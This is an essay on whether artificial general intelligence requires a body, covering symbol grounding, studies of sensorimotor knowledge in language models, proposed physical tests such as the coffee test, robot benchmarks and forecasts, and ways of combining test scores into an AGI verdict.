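At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing considered two ways to educate a machine. It could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or it could be given "the best sense organs that money can buy" and taught English as a child is, by having things pointed out and named. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both. He was not much concerned about whether the machine had legs or eyes, because he thought Helen Keller's example showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

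Keller is a weaker example than she seems, because she didn't lose her sight and hearing until she was nineteen months old and her education depended on touch. Blaise Agüera y Arcas has also used the education of deafblind children to argue that language can make up for missing senses. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev reply with a Soviet case in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). Official propaganda celebrated four pupils from a school in Zagorsk, supposedly deaf and blind from birth, who graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. In fact, all four had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak. Two could still hear a little, and the other two could see well enough to cross the city by public transport.

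Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. People therefore probably need senses to develop thought, but machines may not, since they can learn from text without being able to see or touch a page. Models without bodies have helped to solve open problems in mathematics and have learned unfamiliar games, so much of what people call intelligence can develop without a body.

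A defender of the claim can answer that these models learned from people who did have bodies. The recipes in the training data, for example, come from people who have cooked. This is true, but it changes the claim to say only that intelligence needs bodies somewhere in its past, a condition that a chatbot already meets.

*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023), a position paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues more boldly that general intelligence cannot emerge without a body, though it accepts that a machine can acquire many single abilities without one. A planner, for instance, can't choose a feasible route through a building unless it accounts for headroom and how much weight the floor will bear. The paper also argues that language leaves out too much. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that somebody has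 cooked it and that the eater's religion permits it and the eater has no allergy. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm.

The banana example also supports the view that general intelligence does not require a body. Most people learn from others which foods are safe, so someone must have had the experience, but it need not have been the learner. A current chatbot can list the exceptions about pork belly, and a planner can get the headroom from a drawing. Tan and Jaiswal show that general planning requires knowledge of physical limits, but not that a system can get that knowledge only through a body of its own.

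It is also hard to trace a particular failure to the lack of a body. In a discussion of Chen and colleagues' article on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter described asking chatbots to draw a possum and label its body parts. The chatbots drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The commenter blamed their lack of experience of the world. Another thought it was probably an engineering problem, since developers had often built the image components separately and attached them to the language model afterwards. The same discussion includes a report that chatbots decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that they train on written judgments, which leave out some of the judges' reasons. That is a gap in the text, which a body would not fill.

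A body may still make general intelligence much easier to achieve, even if it isn't required. Fellous and colleagues argue that an agent that explores its surroundings, changes them and gets hurt by them will learn for itself what is worth seeking or avoiding. Some researchers also expect physical experience to reduce the amount of text a learner needs. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

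### Words and the things they name

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad proposed connecting some words directly to things through the senses and building the others from these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen a zebra.

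Harnad also wanted a harder version of Turing's test, the "total Turing test", in which a robot must deal with both words and objects as people do. For example, it would have to discuss zebras and pick one out in a field. This test would check the meaning claim and the task claim together, so a chatbot's failure would not show which claim explained it.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give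 her any useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded, in words that Chalmers quotes, that a system trained only on the form of language "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot has read thousands of accounts of bears, sticks and weapons. But that would mean the octopus failed because it had too little text, with too little variety, and not because it lacked a body. If the claim is instead that a machine would not understand even perfect advice that it gave, no test of behaviour could settle it.

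Giving a computer a body might not make it understand anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following rules in English for matching the characters, without understanding any Chinese. Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the characters he received would come from a camera, and some he sent out would move the robot's legs, but he would not know this and would still not understand the characters. If he is right, running a program is never enough for understanding, and giving a chatbot a body would not change that.

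Harnad disagreed with Searle about robots. He argued that light striking a sensor is a physical event that nobody can perform by manipulating symbols, so Searle inside the robot would be doing only part of the robot's work. This is a fair reply to the claim that Searle had reproduced the whole system, but it doesn't explain why the sensor's part should add meaning.

Chalmers answers the meaning claim more directly. Most people who think about Barack Obama have never met him. They can think about him because his name reached them through a chain of speakers and writers that started with people who had. A system that only reads text is at the end of the same chain, so if it can think at all, it can think about Obama, and about water. Chalmers grants that words for sensations are different. He compares the system to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has learned every physical fact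 about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen red. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably, but her grasp of it is incomplete.

That seems about right, and it leaves only a weak form of the claim about meaning plausible. It also fits the finding that people born blind reason about colours much as sighted people do. Theories of grounding need not require a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* notes that a concept may also be grounded in the situation, or in regularities in the environment such as the downward pull of gravity. Harnad still holds that language models have no sensorimotor grounding at all. In *Language writ large*, he suggests that they do so well without it because human language has built-in constraints that show up only in very large amounts of text.

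### What models learn from text and images

Researchers can test part of this by comparing a model trained only on text with one whose training included some other contact with the world. Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that if the two models' internal representations do not differ measurably, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the concepts in question. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) sets out the opposite prediction, that if experience is decisive, models trained on text, on captioned pictures or through physical action should organise their concepts in ways incompatible with one another.

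Colour is a convenient test because scientists have a standard map of how people see it, in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text arranged colour words in a way that partly matched this map. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports only a weak match with human vision, which did not last through the network's successive layers of calculation, although its models arranged colours in much the same way from one language to another. These models had apparently learned how people talk about colours rather than how colours look.

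The results are more favourable for spatial knowledge. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites experiments in which text-only models learned to apply words such as "left" and "right" to navigation. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) describes a model that learned without words, only by exploring at random, and whose internal states came to reflect direction and position. Models seem able to acquire this sort of knowledge through either text or movement.

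In the broadest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had four models rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales, using the instructions earlier studies had given to people. Seven scales did not directly concern the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is. Six measured how much one experiences a thing through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell. Five measured how much one experiences it through actions with a particular part of the body, such as the torso. Xu and colleagues checked whether each model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as another person's did. The table shows on how many scales they found no evidence that the model fell short.

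| Model | Training input | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on the ratings that depend most on the body. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports correlations with average human ratings, where 1 means the model put the words in the same order as people and 0 means no relation. Both GPT models scored above 0.9 on how pleasant words are, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58 on how much an experience involves the feet or legs.

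Training on images seems to have helped. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily people can picture something. The improvement was generally larger on scales more closely related to vision. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, did not match people on any sensory scale in the table.

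In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. People often write about how things look, smell and feel, so a text-only model still gets some sensory information indirectly. Its failures may therefore reflect what people rarely write down, such as what their torso does when they pick a flower.

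A little more text might be enough to bring a language model's sensory and movement ratings of words closer to people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. They measured how closely the model and people agreed about which words are alike. For example, pasta and roses both have a smell, but pasta is more like noodles. Agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, the model's ratings of movement improved too.

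The model achieved its high scores without acquiring a body, so its low scores before training can't show that good scores require one. However, a version trained on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings improved only slightly on the rating test, so what the model learned was evidently tied to the form of the exercise. Its high scores may reflect practice at filling in a questionnaire about smells rather than much new knowledge of them.

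Another study found that newer models can give human-like ratings and still describe concepts in an unhuman way. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each model abstract words such as "justice" and asked what came to mind. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. A second language model sorted the answers into categories, such as the senses, inner feelings, social life and mere word association. (When people re-sorted the answers of three models, the results hardly changed.)

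Chlapanis and colleagues then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words, which is a stricter test than comparing totals. Suppose half of people's answers for "art" concern the senses, a quarter for "adventure" and none for "theory". If a model's shares for the same words are none, a quarter and half, the averages match but the correlation is −1. In a separate test, the models rated nouns on 14 scales, as in Xu and colleagues' study. The human figures in the table are the expected agreement between two groups of people.

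| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what comes to mind, 293 abstract words | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| The same with a different design, 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns on given scales | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models gave better ratings, but their lists were no more humanlike. The ability to process images did not close the gap either. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

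The models could rate the words fairly well when asked, so they seem to have much of the relevant information but not to use it unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues call this a gap in grounding. The gap may partly reflect style, because developers train chatbots to give tidy, dictionary-like answers, and versions without that later training gave answers moderately closer to people's. In either case, the result concerns similarity to humans, and a machine might connect "justice" with different things from most people and still reason about it well.

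### Whether physical tasks count

The task claim does not depend on any theory of the mind. If AGI means being able to do what people can do, and people can tie knots, then a system that can't tie knots falls short to that extent. Some definitions avoid this by leaving out motor skill. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, doubts that Chen and colleagues are justified in doing so. Chen and colleagues describe general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues reply that the demand is anthropocentric. But their definition was already anthropocentric, because it is based on human tasks. Story concludes that the radio alien might be intelligent without having AGI in their sense.

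Chen and colleagues can avoid this objection because their definition includes the words "cognitive" and "almost all". They hold that motor abilities "are separable from general intelligence". In a University of California article about their work, Johnson gives one of their comparisons: an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and people are no less intelligent for being unable to. This comparison doesn't answer Story, because definitions of AGI don't use octopuses' abilities as the standard.

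The word "cognitive" is a better defence, but its boundary has to be defined. Deciding whether a wardrobe will fit round the bend in the stairs is surely cognitive, but tilting it at the right moment while a friend holds the other end is harder to classify. Tan and Jaiswal consider the proposal to leave navigation and motor control to robotics and limit AGI to planning and reasoning. They object that one could exclude vision and language on the same grounds, until only abstract reasoning remained. Early AI research tried to study reasoning in that isolated form, and they think it oversimplified the problem.

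Efimov and colleagues set the strictest criterion. They call a machine general only if it can operate freely in four kinds of surroundings, which differ in whether they are virtual or physical and whether the interaction uses words. A chatbot works in the verbal virtual kind and a program that plays video games in the non-verbal virtual kind. Stephen Hawking would have failed this test if it were applied literally to people. That is a reason not to treat physical skill as a condition of intelligence, but it is still reasonable to count it as part of a typical person's range of abilities. A claim that AGI has arrived should therefore say whether it includes physical work, since this matters to a care home even if it doesn't to a tax office.

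Tan and Jaiswal argue that, because there is no agreed test for AGI, recognition will depend on what convinces people. They expected most discerning researchers to hold out until a robot had coped with ordinary life for an extended period. Chen and colleagues did not require such evidence before judging that AGI had been reached. Still, that success would be unusually hard to fake, because the real world doesn't repeat itself and there are no test questions to leak in advance.

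### Simulated bodies and computer interfaces

Many AI systems now fall between a chatbot and a robot. Some operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Others control a simulated body in a virtual room, where objects fall and block the way. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it acts on its own, senses and affects its surroundings, has a body with physical limits and keeps an identity over time. The last condition excludes any system that starts afresh with every session. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows virtual environments, so it is odd that they require a robot for the demonstration.

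The entries below apply the four claims to each kind of system. They are inferences from the arguments above.

| Claim | Computer interface | Simulated body |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Not enough if a body must have physical limits; enough if feedback is what matters | Enough on Fellous and colleagues' definition |
| Developmental | Gives practice in acting and seeing the result, but none with weight or balance | Gives both, as far as the simulation is accurate |
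| Meaning | Direct contact with files and buttons, but not with cups | Direct contact with simulated cups |
| Task | Not enough | Not enough, though useful for practice |

Conner's version of the embodiment requirement, that general intelligence must respond to feedback, is the easiest to meet. A program that edits code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again gets feedback from something outside itself, as Astra did in its games. Anyone who thinks this is insufficient has to explain what a system can learn from bumping into a table that it can't learn from an error message. Possible answers include weight, pain and the impossibility of undoing a mistake, but a simulation can imitate all of these to some extent.

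The meaning claim raises another difficulty if the body is simulated. Chalmers argues that what a word refers to can depend on the speaker's surroundings. If an agent had learned "water" only from a simulated sink, its word might refer to simulated water instead of real water. Talking to people would help, because their word "water" traces back to real water. But a chatbot already has that link, so the simulated body would add nothing in this respect.

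It is unclear when an input counts as a sense. A model receives a picture as a string of numbers, and one could type the same numbers into a text-only model. Chalmers finds it puzzling that such a small change in format should determine whether a model can see. He is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model that handled the numbers well enough would have a kind of sense. If so, the boundary between having senses and lacking them is much less sharp in machines than in people.

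The task claim does not raise this puzzle. A simulated arm can learn to pour coffee, and the skill may carry over to a real arm, but only a test on a physical robot can show whether it does.

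## Testing physical competence

If a definition of AGI includes physical work, judging whether a system meets it requires seeing a robot do such work. Most proposed tests describe a single impressive feat but don't specify how often the robot must succeed or what counts as failure.

### Coffee, college and flat-pack furniture

In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the idea to a PC World interview of July 2007, in which Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever do this. Two years later, a participant in a workshop at the University of Tennessee turned the remark into a test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the proposer's own account, calls it a "pons asinorum", an early hurdle that weak students fail to clear. The paper that came out of the workshop, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General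 Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), calls it the equivalent of the Turing test for AGI with a body. The first description seems more accurate, since failing the test shows that a robot lacks an ordinary human ability, but a robot that passes may be unable to do much else.

The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home. It has to knock or ring, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots.

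The proposer argued that the test would be hard to cheat. Programming a robot by hand for every kitchen would cost far more than building a coffee maker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass would be to build a machine that could learn any similar chore. A commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* closes the obvious loophole by banning built-in coffee makers. But the economics have changed since 2009, because a company can now pay people to steer a robot through coffee-making in hundreds of kitchens and train a neural network on the recordings. The resulting robot might pass the test but be unable to do another chore, such as making a sandwich. A tester can guard against this by asking for a second, unannounced chore after the coffee is made.

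In Ben Goertzel's "robot college student" test, a robot has to enrol at a university, attend classes as other students do and get a degree. MIRI considers this probably harder than making coffee. The physical skill required depends on the course, because a chemistry student has to handle glassware, while a philosophy student mainly has to get to class. The test also takes years and produces only one result.

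*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* lists assembling IKEA furniture among the things a median person can do. In 2018, two robot arms at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore put together the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but the researchers had programmed the order of the steps for that chair. A test of general ability would use furniture that the developers had never seen and give the robot only the printed instructions.

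### The model car and the forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and only one includes robotics. That question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), requires a system that can assemble a one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. A copy under the same title on Manifold, another forecasting site, gives the full conditions. The other Metaculus question asks about "weakly general" AI, and its criteria differ in much more than leaving out the model car.

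| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90 per cent on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; a good score in school-leavers' mathematics, with fewer than ten past SAT exams in the training data | At least 75 per cent in every subject of a large question set, and 90 per cent on average |
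| Other skills | Exploring all of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | 90 per cent on interview-level programming problems, counting only first answers |
| Physical work | None | The model car |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both questions require a single system rather than a set of specialised programs. The gap between the forecasts shrank from about six years to about three, almost entirely because forecasters now expect the version with robotics sooner. They are still very unsure of the date, with the middle half of their forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

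The general question also sets a harder conversation test, so the remaining three years aren't simply the time robots need to catch up with chatbots. The weaker question has a condition about past exams that a model trained on much of the internet could hardly prove it meets. This condition may be delaying the weaker forecast for reasons unrelated to ability, in which case robots are more than three years behind.

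The car condition is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. One successful demonstration is enough, though one success doesn't show that a robot can do the job reliably. The whole question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions.

### The coffee test as a protocol

Adams and colleagues warn that a loosely specified test may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers can't repeat or compare with other results. Their own rules for the coffee test don't set a time limit, a pass mark or the number of homes. A usable version could go as follows.

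1. Recruit at least 30 homes with varied layouts and equipment. The developers freeze the robot's software before they learn the addresses, and confirm that none of their training data comes from those homes.
2. Ban remote operators. If the robot's model runs in a data centre, an examiner monitors the connection and sits with the developers' staff, so that nobody can steer the robot or send it hints.
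3. Let the robot bring neither coffee nor a coffee maker.
4. Have each householder place an order, such as "strong, with a little milk", and answer questions without volunteering advice.
5. Set the time limit in advance, for example at three times the median time that human visitors take.
6. Count an attempt as a failure if the coffee is late, missing or wrong, if anyone touches the robot, if it breaks something or creates a hazard, or if the examiner has to stop it. Attempts count from the moment the robot reaches the door, so a flat battery on the doorstep is a failure.
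7. Send people who have never been in these homes to do the same task under the same rules. Put everything back in its place between visits, and decide by lot whether the person or the robot goes first.

Adams and colleagues suggest a ten-year-old as the human standard. They say that after a week of practice in various homes, a child could make coffee in the vast majority of others, but the proposer called this a guess in an earlier account. The human visits would replace the guess with a measurement, though adults may be a safer choice because the task involves boiling water.

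Even a perfect score leaves more doubt than most people expect. If the robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it succeeds in n homes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Homes visited, all successfully | Failure rate the tester cannot rule out |
|---|---|
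| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |

A robot that succeeds in all 30 homes may therefore still fail in about one home in ten. If it fails in one of the 30, the possible failure rate rises to 15 per cent. The Metaculus demonstration corresponds to the first row.

These figures assume 30 different homes, chosen at random. Ten attempts in each of three homes would also make 30, but that would be a much weaker test. Suppose the robot can't use pod machines, and a fifth of homes have nothing else. A test in three homes has a 51 per cent chance of including none of those homes and so missing the problem. With 30 homes, the chance is about one in 800.

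The same caution applies to the comparison with people. If the robot succeeds in all 30 homes and the human visitors in 28, its lead depends on the two homes where only the robot succeeded. A robot no better than the visitors would come out ahead in both about a quarter of the time, the same chance as two tossed coins both landing heads.

### From pictures to movement

Current robot models mostly learn by imitation. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The resulting vision-language-action model takes in the latest camera images, an instruction such as "put the mug under the spout" and usually the current position of the robot's joints. It outputs how far each joint should move and how wide the gripper should open, often for the next second or so. The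 robot carries out some of these movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

In its simplest form, training reduces the loss

loss = Σ (predicted movement − operator's movement)², summed over all joints and moments

If the operator turned the wrist by 10 degrees and the model predicted 7, that joint adds the squared error, 9, to the loss. Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off course, the scene differs slightly from those in training, which makes the next movement slightly worse, and the errors build up. One remedy is to let the robot act for itself, record the situations it gets into and have a person supply the right movement for each.

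*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two other approaches. World-action models also predict what will happen next, which helps them choose useful movements. In the "code as policies" approach, a language model writes a short program that calls ready-made tools for finding and gripping objects. This lets a general-purpose model direct a robot without controlling every joint, and the best coding models of 2026 have renewed interest in the approach.

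A vision-language-action model that takes in new images can detect that the mug has moved and reach for it again, so the survey overstates its criticism that these models work "open-loop", without checking the results of their movements. But many of these systems have no separate step for checking whether the coffee went into the mug, or for changing the plan if it did not.

### New homes, new objects and new bodies

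A robot can learn to work well in one kitchen and still fail in another. To measure transfer, testers should change one thing at a time, first the home, then the objects, then the robot. If a robot fails in an unfamiliar kitchen with an unfamiliar kettle and a new gripper, testers can't tell which of the three changes caused the failure.

In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published an experiment on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes. It trained versions of its π0.5 model on household tasks in different numbers of places and tested them in places they had not seen. Performance improved with the number of training places. At about 100, the model did roughly as well as a version trained in the test places themselves. This comparison separates the difficulty of the chores from the difficulty of working somewhere new.

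Transfer to a new body is harder to define. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, point out that calling a robot "unseen" is vague, because the robot might differ from the training robots by one longer finger or by having wheels instead of legs. They want researchers to specify the differences, how the model controls the robot, and any information the model receives about the new body. Researchers should also report whether the model worked at once (zero-shot) or after some practice (few-shot). Making coffee for the first time is an easier test when the model has already used the same arms to wash dishes than when it has never used the body before.

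Ai and colleagues also distinguish between copying a movement and finding another way to reach the goal. One robot may unfold a shirt by shaking it, while a weaker one has to open it one fold at a time. People constantly find other ways to do things. Someone with an arm in a sling, for example, may hold a coffee jar between her knees to unscrew the lid. A robot that found such a solution by itself would provide better evidence of general intelligence than one that repeated a familiar movement with different joints.

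Variety in training seems to help here too. Existing collections of robot data cover only about a hundred bodies. In an earlier study of walking robots, Ai and colleagues generated about a thousand bodies in simulation and found that training a model on more bodies improved its control of new ones more than training it on more data from the same bodies. Walking is much simpler than cooking, however, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear how far the benefit extends.

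### Demonstrations and trials

A video of a robot making coffee shows only that the robot succeeded once. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of recording at least one success. Viewers therefore need to know how many attempts were made, as well as whether the robot had practised in that kitchen, whether the video runs at normal speed and who was controlling the robot. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it said that a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it did not yet know. Video of Neo doing housework is therefore not evidence of intelligence unless the company says who was controlling it.

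Barreiros and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran a good trial, first released in 2025, comparing models trained on many tasks with models trained on a single task. They ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, in random order, and the people running the real trials did not know which model was in control. Models trained on many tasks first needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. The results support a claim about transfer, though the trials took place in controlled settings rather than unfamiliar kitchens.

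Physical Intelligence has reported results on a wider range of chores. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a set of tasks, such as washing a greasy frying pan, and graded them bronze, silver and gold. The company collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks it tried and trained its π0.6 model on them. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average and made 72 per cent progress, which means they often completed much of a task before failing. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model with no previous training on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 per cent progress.

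That comparison suggests that a robot needs a good deal of earlier practice in moving before knowledge of frying pans from text and pictures is much use for washing one. The 52 per cent figure is less informative about unfamiliar chores, because the company trained for each task and published the result itself. The company also said that it had not done everything possible to raise the success rate, so its robots might do better.

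Simulated trials are easier to repeat than physical ones. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams submitted programs for 50 long household tasks in virtual homes, and the winner scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. A simulated task can be easier than the real one because real homes add wear, glare and wet hands, but it can also be harder if the simulator models contact between objects badly.

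Another kind of test has a general language model direct a robot in tasks that don't require manual dexterity. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, the model directed a robot vacuum cleaner fitted with a camera. Its tasks were steps in delivering butter to someone in an office, such as working out which package probably contained the butter and waiting for the person to take it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people directing the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models did worst at planning routes with several stages and at understanding the social side of the job. A Google model trained specifically to reason about physical surroundings did no better than the general models.

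Butter-Bench is good evidence about the models of 2025, because human operators did far better with the same robot. But it predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, which planned better than the human baseline in unfamiliar games, so the 40 per cent score is probably out of date.

The more recent survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* grades robots from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where the robot can work anywhere. At level 3, a robot follows spoken instructions through several steps, but a person must be ready to help when asked. At level 4, it completes long jobs with nobody on site to intervene. Passing the coffee test in 30 unfamiliar homes would require something close to level 4. The survey found no evidence that any robot had worked at level 4 for a sustained period across a broad and properly tested range of conditions.

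### Finding the cause of a failure

When a robot drops a cup, the cause may be its hardware, motor control, perception or planning. Testers can often identify the cause by replacing one part of the system at a time and repeating the task.

To find out why a robot keeps dropping a cup, testers should begin by having a skilled person steer it, seeing only what its cameras see. If the person keeps dropping the cup too, the gripper is probably too weak or the cameras are badly placed. If the person succeeds, the hardware is good enough and the software is at fault. The testers can then give the software the cup's exact position. If that solves the problem, the fault was in perception. If it doesn't, they can also supply a correct list of steps, and success would suggest that the fault was in planning. A robot that knows where the cup is and what to do with it, but still drops it, has poor motor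 control. Each version of the test needs several attempts, since one success could be luck.

Simpler exercises can locate a fault before the robot is tested in someone's kitchen. In one that Adams and colleagues propose for a "robot preschool", a teacher bends the robot's body into a position, and the robot has to stand up normally and then return to that position. A robot that fails has trouble sensing or controlling its own limbs, even if it knows how to make coffee.

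Only some of these faults count against a robot's intelligence. Pouring the water before fetching a cup is a failure of planning, and it would count against a person too. Mistaking the sugar for salt may be a failure of understanding or may be caused by a dirty lens. A burnt-out motor is not evidence about the robot's intelligence. Motor control is disputed, because those who follow Dreyfus regard bodily skill as a large part of intelligence, while Chen and colleagues treat it as separate.

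A judge whose definition includes physical work should still count every failure against the whole system, because the householder gets no coffee whatever the cause. A second figure can leave out hardware failures. If a robot succeeds in 21 of 30 homes and breaks down in four, its success rate is 70 per cent overall and 81 per cent in the 26 homes where its hardware worked. Because the developer has an incentive to blame every failure on hardware, the testers must agree on what counts as a hardware failure before the first visit, and somebody other than the developer should decide each case.

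## Combining test results into a verdict

Suppose a system learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do, but forgets them overnight and cannot make coffee. Whether it counts as AGI depends on how the judge combines those results, and sensible rules for combining them can lead to opposite verdicts.

### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, combines test results into one number. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory draws on about a century of research in which people took many different mental tests and researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others,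 which suggests that the tests draw on the same broad ability. The broad abilities are correlated too, and psychologists call what they have in common *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that debates about general intelligence in machines have largely ignored this research, which already defines the term.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at ten domains, worth ten marks each.

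| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
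| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a shopping list from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List words that are palindromes | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A system with a total of 100 counts as AGI. The score leaves out movement and touch, and its examples are all in English. Scoring is based on specified tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available, but two graders may reach different totals.

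The theory is a good guide to what to test but a weaker one to how to combine the results, because its correlations come from people, whose abilities usually develop together. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering the previous day, which no healthy adult would do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) expects AI to continue to have both superhuman and subhuman abilities, and argues that any attempt to reduce general intelligence to a single quantity will be arbitrary.

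### Averages and minimums

The ten-domain total is an ordinary average, so a strength can make up for a weakness. GPT-5's ten for mathematics and zero for storage count the same as five for each. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the domains depend on one another and that excellent mathematics cannot replace a missing memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

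geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the product zero. A stricter rule takes the lowest domain score as the result. The table applies these rules to GPT-5, to a hypothetical GPT-5 with three marks for storage, and to a system that is perfect except for storage. All figures are percentages.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some storage | Perfect except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
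| Ordinary average | 57 | 60 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 30 | 0 |

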